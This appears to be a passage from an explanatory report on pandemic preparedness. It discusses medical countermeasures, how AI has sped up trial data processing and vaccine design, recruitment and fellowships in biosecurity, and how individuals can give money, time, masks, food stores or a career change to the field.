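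The retreat has been uneven since then. In December 2025, CEPI agreed to put up to $54 million into the bird flu vaccine that the US government had dropped. In 2026, a federal panel backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine (CIDRAP, *Moderna’s mRNA flu vaccine gets thumbs up from federal vaccine panel*). Live Science's *The FDA approved a new mRNA vaccine* cautions that approval doesn't necessarily mean the government has embraced the technology. The US State Department is among the backers of the CEPI programme developing Moderna's Ebola candidate.

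The steepest cuts have been to drug research rather than vaccines, according to the secretariat that tracks the 100 Days Mission. The closures included a network of American antiviral centres that began in 2022 with $577 million. ASPR's *BARDA Announces SMART Antiviral Prize Concept Stage Winners* (2026) describes a smaller effort that BARDA has since started, a $150 million competition for drugs that each work against several viruses in one family. The nine winners so far receive $2.5 million each and are working on the families that include dengue and chikungunya. They are still looking for promising compounds, so an approved drug is probably years away.

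### Whether AI has shortened a step

The clearest measured gain is in data processing at the end of a trial. Pfizer says a machine-learning tool helped it prepare its COVID-19 trial data for analysis in 22 hours instead of about a month. That is the company's own comparison, but a month is a large part of a 100-day target.

Faster vaccine design would save much less time against a familiar kind of virus. Design took two days in 2020, so cutting it to zero would have shortened the wait for a vaccine by less than 1 per cent. AI could matter more for an unfamiliar pathogen, where scientists wouldn't know which protein to copy. Some tools improve the choice of what goes into a vaccine without making it available sooner. VaxSeer, from MIT, predicts which flu strains a vaccine should include. In a test on past data, its picks for one type of flu beat the World Health Organization's in nine seasons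 out of ten.

Speeding up drug discovery could save more time. The company Insilico Medicine reported taking 18 months to get from a biological target to a drug candidate for a lung disease, a stage that often takes several years. No one has yet shown a similar saving during an outbreak, and drug candidates still have to go through trials.

### Medical or physical defences first

The 2026 list treats medical countermeasures as a secondary priority, mainly because they take so long to develop, test, make and distribute, but also because a little extra money would probably achieve little in a field that already receives so much. A commenter replied that the list favours cheap projects and that the expensive ones may matter most, especially the industrial capacity to make vaccines and antibiotics quickly.

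Much of this depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. Suppose that an alarm comes when 0.1 per cent of people have been infected (Project 5), and that growth slows as fewer people are left to infect.

| Infections double every | Infected by day 100 | Infected by day 326 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Nearly everyone | Nearly everyone |
| 14 days | 12% | Nearly everyone |
| 30 days | 1% | 65% |
| 60 days | 0.3% | 4% |

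Against the fastest pathogen, a vaccine ready on day 100 would come more than two months too late. Only masks, distancing and clean air could slow the spread enough for it to be useful, so the list is right that those measures have to come first. If they stretched the doubling time to 30 days, the commenter's point would matter just as much. In that case, 99 per cent of people would still be uninfected on day 100, but if the vaccine took another 11 months to reach half the world, as COVID-19 vaccines did, most of those people would catch the disease before they could be vaccinated.

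The case for medicine is stronger against a slow, silent pathogen, because masks don't help people who are already infected when it is detected. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, had a first drug by 1987 and had combinations that kept most patients alive by 1996, but there is still no vaccine. The 13 years between identifying the virus and having effective treatment is longer than the eight to ten years HIV typically takes to cause lethal symptoms, so an airborne equivalent could kill many of the first people infected unless drug development were much faster.

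Snyder-Beattie points out that an attacker can pick a pathogen nobody has prepared for. This is a strong objection to stockpiles of particular drugs, a weaker one to prototype vaccines, and a much weaker one to factories, trial networks and laboratories that start work once they have the pathogen's sequence. This rapid response is the fourth of his pillars, and he has a hunch that medicine could in principle counter any biological weapon.

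Antibiotic capacity is harder to assess. A few existing antibiotics might work against mirror bacteria (Project 2), but the world uses about 50 billion daily doses of all antibiotics combined a year. Protecting eight billion people every day for a year would take nearly 3 trillion, about 60 times as many. Extra factories could make enough to protect essential workers or treat patients, but not enough to replace clean rooms for everyone.

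Much of the remaining disagreement is about whose money is being spent. BARDA alone received $1.8 billion in 2026. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that American agencies have proposed spending $53.3 billion on health emergencies over three years, against $20 billion if funding stays flat. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the proposal lacks a cohesive plan. A donor's $10 million would add about half a per cent to BARDA's yearly budget, but it could pay for a year or more of research on home clean rooms. Governments can afford factories and trial networks as well as masks, and should pay for all of them. A private donor will usually do more good by funding physical defences, unless the recent cuts have left a small, specific gap.

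### What a non-specialist can do

Healthy adults can volunteer for vaccine trials. People in the UK can register with the NHS service Be Part of Research, and ClinicalTrials.gov lists studies in the United States and many other countries. Volunteers read about the risks, have a medical check, receive the vaccine or a placebo, and return for blood tests over several months. New Vision's *First person vaccinated during trial of new Ebola jab* (2026) describes a 37-year-old in Oxford who received the first dose of the university's Ebola vaccine eight weeks after researchers began work on it.

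Most side effects are sore arms, tiredness and fever, but serious harm is possible, and early trials are run partly to detect it. In 2006, six men in London received a new antibody drug within minutes of one another, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, and researchers now usually give a risky new product to one or two people first and wait before continuing. Volunteers can leave at any time. Before joining, they may want to ask who pays if they are injured and whether taking part would prevent them from having another vaccine later. Famous outbreaks attract plenty of volunteers, so someone probably contributes more by joining a trial of a little-known prototype vaccine when there is no major outbreak.

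In a human challenge study, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to see whether a vaccine works or how a disease develops. Such a study can take around a hundred people instead of tens of thousands. In a typhoid challenge study published in 2017, a new vaccine prevented about 55 per cent of infections, and later trials among children in Nepal found that it prevented around 80 per cent of cases. Researchers choose young, healthy volunteers, infect them with a small dose, isolate them where necessary and treat them promptly. An independent ethics committee must approve the study first.

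These precautions don't remove the risk. In Britain's first COVID-19 challenge study, 36 people aged 18 to 29 received the virus. None became seriously ill, but most of those infected lost some of their sense of smell, and a few still had problems six months later. The study started in March 2021, after vaccines were in use, because preparing the virus and the facilities took so long. Challenge studies are also unethical for a lethal disease without a reliable treatment, which rules out the worst pathogens. They are most useful for testing prototype vaccines against milder relatives of those pathogens before an emergency. The non-profit 1Day Sooner helps people find challenge studies and campaigns for volunteers' interests.

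People who can't take part in a trial can press for money and faster approvals. They could ask whether their government will contribute to CEPI's 2027 to 2031 plan or, in Britain, how much of its pledge of "up to" £100 million it will pay. Trial reform may be cheaper. Britain's RECOVERY trial recruited patients in ordinary hospitals with short forms and simple procedures, and within about three months it found that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by a third. People could write to their health ministry to ask whether it has a similar trial ready to restart, with ethics approval and contracts already in place.

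Staying up to date on vaccinations has almost no direct effect on existential risk, but it protects people and those around them, and leaves hospitals with more room in a bad winter. Yearly demand for flu vaccine also keeps open many of the factories that would make a pandemic flu vaccine. Many trials exclude people who have had another vaccine in the previous few weeks, so anyone who plans to join one should ask the organisers about timing before getting vaccinated.

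## Project 10: Raising awareness and recruiting people

Several of the other projects have very few people working on them. At most about 70 people in total work full-time on mirror bacteria (Project 2), DNA security (Project 3) and pandemic masks (Project 6). This project aims to make the danger of engineered pandemics more widely known and to find people who will lead the work against it.

One of the ten entries on the 2026 list calls for raising awareness, especially among people in a position to act. Another calls for headhunters to find a leader for every project on the list. The list's author thinks a leader's lack of technical credentials rarely holds a project back, because someone with commitment and good judgement can bring in specialists.

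Renaissance Philanthropy, a non-profit that trains people to design research programmes, also expects that people with credible plans for spending biosecurity money will soon be harder to find than the money. It says funders plan to put hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly billions, into biosecurity over the coming years. The two opinions aren't independent, since Coefficient Giving employs the list's author and supports Renaissance Philanthropy's biosecurity training.

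### Who the 160 are

The list gives a rough count of about 160 people whose full-time job is reducing existential biological risk. The count includes everyone at organisations devoted to the problem, even staff who care more about ordinary pandemics. It excludes people who spend only part of their time on biosecurity, and people whose work helps but isn't aimed at the worst threats.

The count therefore excludes most of the people who would respond to a pandemic. According to *Enumerating the State and Local Public Health Workforce During the COVID-19 Response*, American state and local health departments alone employ about 239,000 people. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts US biodefence spending at $27 billion in 2026, up from an estimated $17 billion in 2019, and that money pays for many more workers.

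The total depends heavily on who is counted. If one in 500 of those health department employees spent a tenth of their time on extreme threats, they would add the equivalent of 48 full-time workers to the 160, an increase of nearly a third. The figure of 160 is a fair estimate of how many people work mainly on the worst cases, but it isn't a good measure of how many could help in an emergency.

The list's author thinks the number is small partly because public health agencies have mostly treated engineered pathogens as outside their remit, while biodefence agencies have concentrated on weapons like those armies developed in the past. These are his impressions from working in the field, but they suggest that some people in those two professions could be recruited without changing employer.

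### Progress on the list's goals

| Goal | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Three journalists cover the subject full-time | End of 2027 | Apparently none |
| Ten newsletters on the platform Substack write about it regularly | End of 2027 | About seven newsletters, on a loose count that includes other platforms |
| The average university graduate names it among the ten most pressing threats to society | End of 2027 | Unknown |
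| Every project on the list has a capable owner | End of 2026 | Some do, and several apparently don't |

News organisations occasionally cover the subject. The open letter on DNA screening (Project 3) led to articles in *The Wall Street Journal*, *Wired*, *The Verge* and *Vox*, according to *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026*. A full-time reporter would also follow what happened next, such as whether the bills passed and the suppliers complied.

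The newsletter goal is the closest to being met. Members of Snyder-Beattie's team write a blog. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Defenses in Depth* describes it as a place for internal research, finished or not. SecureBio and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund each have a newsletter, and *GCBR Organization Updates* collects news from organisations across the field. The weekly Pandora Report (2026), from George Mason University, covers biodefence more broadly. The newsletter directory Reletter lists two more weeklies, *Bio Security Stack* on AI and biosecurity and *Biosafety Now* on responsible research.

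Specialists write nearly all of these for other specialists. The 2023 list *Biosecurity newsletters you should subscribe to* shows that such newsletters already exist. Three more would meet the goal without reaching new readers, so one good newsletter for the general public would be worth more.

Nobody appears to have asked graduates the question in the third goal. The nearest evidence is an American poll, Research!America's *How concerned are you that there will be another pandemic* (2026), in which 30 per cent of respondents were very concerned about another pandemic in their lifetime and 42 per cent were somewhat concerned. The poll didn't mention engineered pathogens or have people rank pandemics against other threats. A polling company could find the answer by putting one question to graduates.

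The fourth goal will probably be missed. ProEquip is working on masks in the United States, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund helps coordinate policy on mirror bacteria. Patel and Richards, from Snyder-Beattie's team, supervise trainees researching protective equipment, improvised shelters and cheap particle sensors. But supervised research isn't the same as taking responsibility for a finished product, and nobody seems to have publicly taken charge of enlarging food reserves.

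Renaissance Philanthropy's search is the most direct attempt to fill such gaps. It planned to choose 10 to 14 people, give each a mentor, and help them design programmes in areas including respirators, DNA screening and food stockpiling. The training runs from late October 2026 to February 2027, when participants present their plans to possible funders, so any leaders it produces will arrive after the deadline.

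### Whether courses and fellowships work

People usually enter the field through a short course followed by a fellowship, where they spend about two months on a research project with a mentor. The organisers themselves reported all the results below.

| Programme | People | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's biosecurity course | Over 100 in the 2023 pilot and 150 in the May 2024 round | Some work at SecureBio and Coefficient Giving, but BlueDot gives no overall rate |
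| Oxford Biosecurity Group's research projects | 51 researchers in 2024 | Mostly stated intentions |
| ERA's fellowship on AI and biosecurity, early 2026 | Cohort size not published | About half had biosecurity jobs within two months or so |
| Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, August to October 2026 | At least 20 planned | No results yet |
| Johns Hopkins fellowship for emerging leaders | 25 in 2026, over 330 in all earlier years | Most already had relevant jobs |

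The figure of 150 students in May 2024 comes from a BlueDot Impact job advertisement, *Biosecurity Specialist*. BlueDot Impact reports in *Biosecurity* that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, but that total includes its AI courses. ERA's total of 200 or more former fellows, in *Alumni outcomes*, also covers AI, and most of the alumni named there work on AI.

The most promising figure comes from Braithwaite (2026), who runs the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, which helped ERA set up its biosecurity fellowship. About half of the fellowship's first cohort had biosecurity jobs by the spring. Such quick success suggests that some fellows were already close to getting a job. If a fellowship takes 20 people, ten end up in the field, and six of those ten would have got there anyway, the fellowship has added four people, which would still be a good result in a field this small.

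No organiser has published an estimate of how many participants would have entered biosecurity without its programme. Organisers could make one cheaply by following up the applicants they narrowly rejected. The Johns Hopkins programme chose its 25 fellows from more than 270 applicants (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*, 2025), so it has many rejected applicants to compare them with. Coefficient Giving has supported the Johns Hopkins, Pivotal and Cambridge programmes, and could ask all three to collect the same data.

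Lin BL published the most detailed evaluation, on the Oxford Biosecurity Group. In the first of two rounds in 2024, a third of those who responded said the project had made them more likely to choose a biosecurity career. In the second, participants rated how seriously they were considering one, and the average rose from about 6.9 to 8.4 out of 10. People who sign up are already interested, so the project has less room to change their minds. Participants also made a median of three contacts they would feel able to ask for a favour, which may help them get a job more than the added enthusiasm does.

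Braithwaite was herself recruited through a discussion group. She was a doctor in Britain's National Health Service and had only just heard of biosecurity when she joined the group, which met weekly in Cambridge. She credits its members with inspiring her to work on the problem, and she eventually left medicine to do so. Her case shows that a small group can change someone's career, but not how often this happens.

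### The risks of publicity

Publicity could give someone the idea of using a pathogen as a weapon, which is one kind of information hazard (Project 1). Raising general awareness adds little to that danger, because people who want such weapons already know about them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make them in the early 1990s, and al-Qaeda pursued them later. Publicizing details of methods is more dangerous and needs the private check described in Project 1.

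False alarms can also reduce public trust. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never spread widely, then stopped when some of them developed a paralysing nerve disorder. Critics cited the episode for decades. Warnings about engineered pandemics are especially prone to this problem because, even if a warning is correct, the pandemic may not happen for 50 years.

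Accurate wording is the best protection against a loss of credibility. Here are two overstated claims, each beside a version that the evidence supports:

| Overstated | Calibrated |
|---|---|
| "AI will soon let anyone make a virus that wipes out humanity." | "Some researchers put the chance of human extinction from a biological catastrophe in the next 100 years at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Nobody can measure it, and a pandemic that kills many millions is more likely." |
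| "Only 160 people are protecting the world from the next pandemic." | "By one specialist's rough count, about 160 people work full-time on preventing pandemics that could end civilisation. Hundreds of thousands work on ordinary outbreaks." |

The first overstated claim gives a date that nobody can know. The word "anyone" also conflicts with the laboratory trial in which only 5 per cent of novices with AI help completed the main tasks (Project 4), although newer models may help more. The calibrated version gives both ends of the range in 80,000 Hours' summary, because a reader who hears only "1 in 100" will take it for a measurement. The calibrated version is still alarming enough to justify buying masks.

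### Leaders wanted, junior jobs scarce

Many jobs in this field don't require a biology degree, as recruiters often tell newcomers. The vacancies in July 2026 included a chief operating officer, software engineers and an operations coordinator. But a job that doesn't require biology may still require ten years of management experience. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's ELBI Fellowship admits only people who have or are studying for an advanced degree, or who have several years of relevant experience (*Apply to the ELBI Fellowship*). Small organisations also rarely have time to train a beginner.

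Competition is strong even for programmes aimed at young people. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, received more than 2,400 applications for its 20 youth fellowships in 2025, so fewer than 1 in 100 succeeded. *Is biosecurity oversaturated*, written by an engineering student, reports more than 300 applicants for every relevant job listed on LinkedIn. That figure comes from one person's search of one website and doesn't show how many applicants were qualified.

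The number of job openings is more encouraging. The 80,000 Hours job board listed 287 biosecurity roles in 2025, and about half were open to people with less than five years' experience. Only 44 were entry-level, though, and junior posts can attract much more experienced applicants. Most of the roles must be in the wider field, because the board listed more jobs in one year than the 160 people in the narrower count. A newcomer could therefore start in public health, government or engineering and move later.

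The field can have too few leaders and too many applicants at once, because each new organisation needs a founder before it can hire anyone. One person who starts a team of five creates more openings than another course would. 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* suggests that entrepreneurial people create their own jobs by founding an organisation or applying for funding. That advice is reasonable for someone who has already built something but risky for a new graduate who hasn't. Recruiters should tell beginners that the reliable route may take five years.

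### What a non-specialist can do

A free course is the best first step because it makes everything else easier to do well. BlueDot's takes 30 hours, either in six days or over six weeks, and requires no knowledge of biology. Students read and write for two or three hours before each session, then discuss the material online for two hours with about eight others and an expert. The four-week course described in *Apply by 10th June Introduction to Biosecurity Online Course* is shorter, at about three hours a week, but long enough for people to find out whether the subject holds their interest.

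Someone who has finished a course can run one. According to *Run a Local Version of the Introduction to Biosecurity Course*, the organisers of the shorter course invited people to teach local versions in 2026, with up to ten participants in each group and standard funding of £660. That round closed in March, but anyone interested can ask about the next. A reading group needs no permission or money. Four to eight people could meet for a month, read one article a week on defences, and finish by testing the fit of reusable masks together (Project 6), so that even members who never change career are better prepared.

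Introducing a capable friend to the field may achieve more than any of this, and it takes an hour. ERA's *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* reports that people are much more likely to apply when someone recommends the fellowship to them. Pivotal (2026), which runs the Frontier Biodefense Fellowship, offered $1,000 for each recommended candidate it accepted. The friends most worth approaching have started companies, managed supply chains or steered a law through a parliament. A specific request, such as "You ran a warehouse for ten years, and this group needs someone to work out how to deliver masks to a million people", is much harder to ignore than a vague message about saving the world. It should come with a named contact and an honest account of the pay and the odds.

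In 2026, the Oxford Biosecurity Group started a database of potential leaders for people who want to lead something but haven't chosen a project, according to a comment on Abbey's call for recruiters. People who already work in logistics, building ventilation or emergency planning could also talk about biological risk with their colleagues, who may not know that their skills apply.

Writing and speaking suit people who already have an audience, such as teachers, local journalists, clergy and newsletter authors. Each piece should give the source and range for any number it cites, and mention one thing the reader can do. A specialist should check a first draft. The field lacks a newsletter for general readers, and someone who writes well for them could start one. Even a few hundred regular readers from outside the field would help. A single article rarely recruits anyone, so writers should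 expect to publish for a year or more before seeing much effect.

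## What one person's money, time or career adds

A contribution adds only what would not have happened without it. A donor who pays for something a large funder was about to pay for mostly saves the funder money. A new employee hired over an equally good candidate changes little beyond their own career.

### Money

Coefficient Giving, which supports many of the organisations working on these projects, gave $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026 (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). It expects more philanthropic money to arrive and says it is limited mainly by staff time.

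A gift of $1,000 is 1/150,000 of that $150 million, but its effect depends less on its size than on how the large funder responds. Suppose an organisation needs $500,000 and Coefficient Giving intends to cover whatever nobody else gives. A $1,000 gift cuts Coefficient Giving's grant to $499,000, so the donor has in effect given it $1,000 to spend on the next project it likes, or to hold until an employee has time to find one. The gift adds its full value only if it doesn't reduce Coefficient Giving's grant, for example because the funder had capped the grant or didn't want to fund that kind of work. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) lists several areas it is much less likely to fund, including metagenomic detection, germicidal ultraviolet light and food reserves.

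Some projects are too small for a large funder. Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness* lists a team of 11. Granting $150 million in eight months means granting about $10,000 for every hour each of them worked, so an hour spent assessing a $1,000 project takes as long as they spend, on average, granting ten times that amount. Someone who already knows and trusts a neighbour can decide in five minutes to buy them $300 of fans and filters for testing a clean room (Project 8).

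Even that gap has narrowed. BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000. The application takes 15 minutes, and BlueDot usually decides in about five days. It has made 1,362 of these grants, worth $4.3 million, or just over $3,000 each on average. The first 77 averaged about $650 and went mostly to people working on AI safety, according to *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants*. A donor whose friend needs money for a biosecurity experiment should suggest applying to BlueDot first, and pay for what BlueDot turns down or can't fund. For instance, BlueDot can't send money to China or India, so a donor in either country who funds a local project isn't replacing a BlueDot grant.

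Election campaigns are the clearest case in which large funders can't replace small donors. Jeff Kaufman of SecureBio explains in *Coming Around to Political Donations* (2026) that most charitable money legally can't go to candidates, and that rich donors face the same limits on direct gifts as everyone else. In the 2025–26 election cycle, an individual could give a federal candidate at most $3,500 per election, so a $1,000 gift was more than a quarter of what a billionaire could give directly. Kaufman now thinks political donations should be his main form of giving.

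There are good reasons to hesitate before giving to a political candidate. Kaufman's first political gift since college went to Carrick Flynn, a candidate who had worked on pandemic preparedness and who lost, though not for lack of money. Kaufman concluded that donors should check early whether voters like a candidate, for example by looking for someone who has already won a local election. Rich donors can also get around the limits on gifts by paying for their own advertising. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had fought a $27 million proxy war over one congressional seat in Manhattan. Political gifts are also public, and a commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* admits to looking up where others have donated, which could matter to anyone who wants a government job later. With the November 2026 midterms over, Americans can next give in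 state races in 2027 and in the primaries for 2028.

### Where a small donor can give

Small donations to biosecurity have been hard to make. One person spent half an hour trying to give $100 and failed, then asked on the EA Forum, *How can I donate to biorisk prevention?* In the replies, the head of an organisation that works on biological risk explained that small donations can take a lot of staff time to process, and suggested that donors email first if they want to give more than about $5,000. Small gifts through an existing donation page avoid this problem because the organisation has already set up what it needs to receive them.

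The choice of funds shrank in 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund*, which had granted more than $3.5 million on behalf of over 2,000 donors, no longer takes gifts. The Long-Term Future Fund is closing too, and its replacement will support biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). Giving What We Can's own fund relied on these two funds, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). Giving What We Can may pass some of the money it has received since October to a nuclear weapons policy fund, and it will hold the rest until it has evaluated new grantmakers in 2027.

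| Recipient | What it works on | Before giving |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Nuclear, AI and biological risks | Giving What We Can lists it but doesn't currently recommend it |
| Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund | Several catastrophic risks | New gifts may go to nuclear weapons policy or wait until 2027 |
| EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund | Mainly AI | Little of it will reach biosecurity |
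| Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | Research and policy on biological threats | Has its own donation page |
| Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) | Nuclear and biological threats | Donors can state a preference, which may not be binding |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | Masks, far-UVC and glycol vapour | Coefficient Giving already supports it |
| SecureBio | Pathogen detection and tests of AI models | Has large grants; ask whether it wants small gifts |

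Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund is the best choice for donors who want a professional to choose the grants and the money to go out soon. According to Giving What We Can's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, it has supported work on masks for the US national stockpile. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* records $1.67 million granted to ten organisations that year, so a $1,000 gift would have been 0.06 per cent of the total, spread across several risks. Donors who want all of their money to go to biosecurity would do better to choose an organisation themselves. GoFundMe's *Blueprint Biosecurity* page accepts small online gifts to that charity, which are tax-deductible in the US. Founders Pledge's *Our biosecurity and pandemic prevention strategy in a nutshell* recommends SecureBio and IBBIS, a group in Geneva that works on DNA screening. Donors can reasonably ask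 any of these organisations whether a large funder would give less if small donors gave more.

Malaria charities (Project 5) are also worth considering for a donor who cares mainly about people alive today. By the superforecasters' estimates, $150 million of biosecurity grants would have to cut the risk from engineered pandemics over ten years by about 4 per cent to save as many lives as the same sum given to malaria charities. That is plausible for masks that last ten years, but nobody has measured it, and the last $1,000 of grants probably achieves less than the average $1,000.

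### Masks, purifiers and food at home

Kaufman (2026), in *Personal Effort to Reduce Biorisk*, found household versions of most of the ten projects on the 2026 list. The list includes national stockpiles of masks and food, and a family can buy its own. It also includes instructions for improvised clean rooms, and a family can buy a purifier now. He had no suggestion for testing the safeguards on DNA synthesis and AI. He argues that people should buy these things for their own benefit, as they would any other useful product, and that other people benefit as well.

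*You Should Get a Reusable Mask* (2025) uses the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 to estimate that a person has about a 0.02 per cent chance of dying in a pandemic each year, or 0.2 per cent over the ten years a mask should last. If the mask halves that risk, and its owner values avoiding death at $14 million, as the US Department of Transportation does, the mask is worth $14,000. It would still be worth buying if that figure were 100 times too high.

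Two pandemics are little evidence for an estimate, but a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusion. The superforecasters gave a combined chance of about 1.8 per cent that a natural or engineered pathogen would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Averaged over the years to 2100, that is a 0.023 per cent chance of dying per decade, and halving it would be worth about $1,600. This assumes that the owner couldn't buy a mask once the pandemic started. Someone who expects to find one then at double the price might as well wait.

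In *Storing Food* (2026), Kaufman estimates that three months of pasta and beans cost $180 a person. A household that eats the food in rotation loses only the roughly $9 a year per person it could have earned by investing the money. If going without stored food in a three-month famine carried a 5 per cent chance of death, storing it would be worthwhile for anyone who put the yearly odds of such a famine above about 1 in 50,000. Storing food is harder for people in small flats, who need the space. Kaufman stored only a little extra pasta when he rented.

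A purifier is harder to justify this way because trials in care homes found little or no effect on infections (Project 7), though it also removes smoke and dust. *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?* points out that any preparation helps only in a disaster that is bad but survivable. That favours cheap things that are useful in many emergencies.

### Whether other people benefit

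Kaufman calls buying early the opposite of hoarding, since it encourages manufacturers to produce more before a disaster and relieves pressure on supply during one. How much it encourages production depends on the product. If a million people each bought a reusable mask and replaced it every ten years, they would support production of 100,000 masks a year. At that rate, a factory would need 120 years to supply even the 12 million American essential workers in the lowest estimate. But a million purifiers need roughly a million new filters every year, and that demand would sustain factories that could also supply clean rooms.

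Kaufman's case is strongest for equipment in daily use. In *Everyday Clean Air*, Kaufman (2025) argues that stockpiles leave factories idle, products clumsy and installers inexperienced, and points out that N95 production took many months to catch up with demand in 2020. If perhaps a tenth of rooms already had air cleaning, a pandemic response could build on that.

Buying a mask before a pandemic relieves pressure on supply, but only slightly. Suppose shops can sell one million masks in the first month of a pandemic and five million people want one. Each has a 20 per cent chance of getting a mask. If half a million of those people had bought theirs years earlier, and the shops had restocked since, the chance for everyone else would rise to about 22 per cent. The masks the early buyers no longer needed would go to whoever reached the shop first, and those people might be able to stay at home.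 Giving a spare mask to a neighbour who works at a power station would therefore do more good than keeping it in a cupboard.

Buying masks after an outbreak begins does harm instead of good, because during a shortage every mask that a household buys is one that a nurse or a lorry driver can't. People who haven't prepared by then should leave masks to those who have to go out.

### Spare time

Five hours a week comes to about 250 hours a year, roughly an eighth of a full-time job. It's easy to waste that time on a project that never gets finished, so it helps to choose one that produces something useful at each stage. For example, Coefficient Giving would like someone to find out whether ordinary household fabrics could replace the filters in a homemade air purifier, and a volunteer could work on that for a weekend or a year.

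| Time | Testing fabric filters | Other tasks of about the same length |
|---|---|---|
| A weekend | Compare several fabrics on one fan with a $70 particle counter | Write to legislators about DNA screening (Project 3); hold a mask-fitting session (Project 6) |
| A month | Repeat the best two on different days, then have friends build them from written instructions | Write case studies for DNA suppliers (Project 3); find out which national laws would cover mirror organisms (Project 2) |
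| A year | Try the design in a dozen homes and publish a guide with a specialist | Run a newsletter for general readers (Project 10); serve on a university's research review committee (Project 2) |

Volunteers also use up other people's time. If a specialist spends 20 hours supervising someone who contributes 30, the field may be worse off, because its main shortage is of experienced staff. A short written result that a specialist can check in ten minutes is much more welcome than an open-ended offer to help.

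### Changing career

Three programmes pay people to move into the field. The table draws on Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* and the rapid grants described above.

| | Coefficient Giving | BlueDot career grants | BlueDot rapid grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | No stated range | $20,000–$200,000 | Up to $20,000 |
| Can the recipient keep a job? | Sometimes | No | Yes |
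| Pays for a degree? | Yes | Rarely | Not its purpose |
| Application | Two statements of up to 250 words, a budget and a CV | About 45 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Usual time to a decision | Six weeks | Two weeks | Five days |

Coefficient Giving looks for people who have thought in detail about how their plan would reduce catastrophic risk and who couldn't find the money elsewhere. BlueDot wants evidence that applicants have already started, such as research, writing or organising, and asks for weekly progress reports, but it doesn't require them to have taken its course. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* also lists funding for journalists and for founders of new organisations, up to $200,000.

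BlueDot's 84 career grants average about $63,000. A software engineer earning $150,000 who left to take a grant of that size for a year would give up about $87,000, plus any employer pension contributions and health insurance. Recipients who find a job early must return the unspent money. BlueDot hasn't published how many recipients found work in the field, and junior posts are scarce (Project 10).

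The success stories come from the funders, who naturally choose good ones. Bryce Cai, who had co-founded a software company for biologists, received a Coefficient Giving grant to move into AI safety, took an internship at SecureBio instead, and now works there full-time. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. The grant probably sped up a move he would have made anyway, which is worth less than causing one but still useful when the work is urgent.

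A crude comparison suggests why the risk can be worth taking. The engineer could stay in their job and donate $15,000 a year, which is 0.01 per cent of $150 million. One more full-time worker adds about 0.6 per cent to a field of 160. Even if the engineer had only a one in ten chance of getting a job, and added half as much as a typical worker because someone else would have filled the post, the expected gain would be 0.03 per cent. Money and people aren't interchangeable, so the threefold difference means little by itself, but it fits Coefficient Giving's view that there are more promising projects than people available to run them. Kaufman made the same move, from earning money for donations to leading detection work at SecureBio.

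### A teacher with $1,000 and five hours a week

Consider an American teacher who lives with one other person.

| Option | Cost | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Donate everything to the Founders Pledge fund | $1,000 | 0.06% of a year's grants, across several risks |
| Masks and three months' food for two | About $420 | Mostly the household's own safety |
| A purifier for the classroom | $165, plus perhaps $100 a year to run | Cleaner air for 25 pupils, and an example for the school |
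| Five hours a week for a year | 250 hours | Work that would cost $10,000 to buy at $40 an hour |

The hours are worth about ten times as much as the money if they go to something useful. A sensible plan would be to spend $60 on two masks, $70 on a particle counter and $265 on the purifier and its first year of running costs, and to build up the food gradually from the ordinary grocery budget. Half of the remaining $600 or so could buy materials for the filter tests, and the other half could go to a biosecurity charity. An introductory course would take the first six weeks, leaving about 220 hours for the tests.

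The classroom purifier might pay for itself. Kaufman imagines a school district that loses $50 for each day a pupil is absent, so preventing six absences would cover the first year's $265. If 25 pupils each missed six days a year through illness, a 4 per cent reduction in those absences would be enough. Detecting an effect that small would require comparing many classrooms, and the teacher could spend the second year persuading the district to do so.

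Teachers could also work full-time during their summer holidays. Ten weeks comes to 400 hours, more than a year of evening work, and a rapid grant could cover living costs so the teacher wouldn't have to resign.

A software engineer with the same budget would probably do more by spending the 250 hours on SecureBio's open-source detection tools (Project 5) than on filters. The engineer gives up more income by leaving a job but can usually find another more easily if the move fails. Three months of unpaid leave would test the idea with much less lost income. Either of them would finish the year with work to show BlueDot or an employer, and know much better whether they wanted to do this work full-time.
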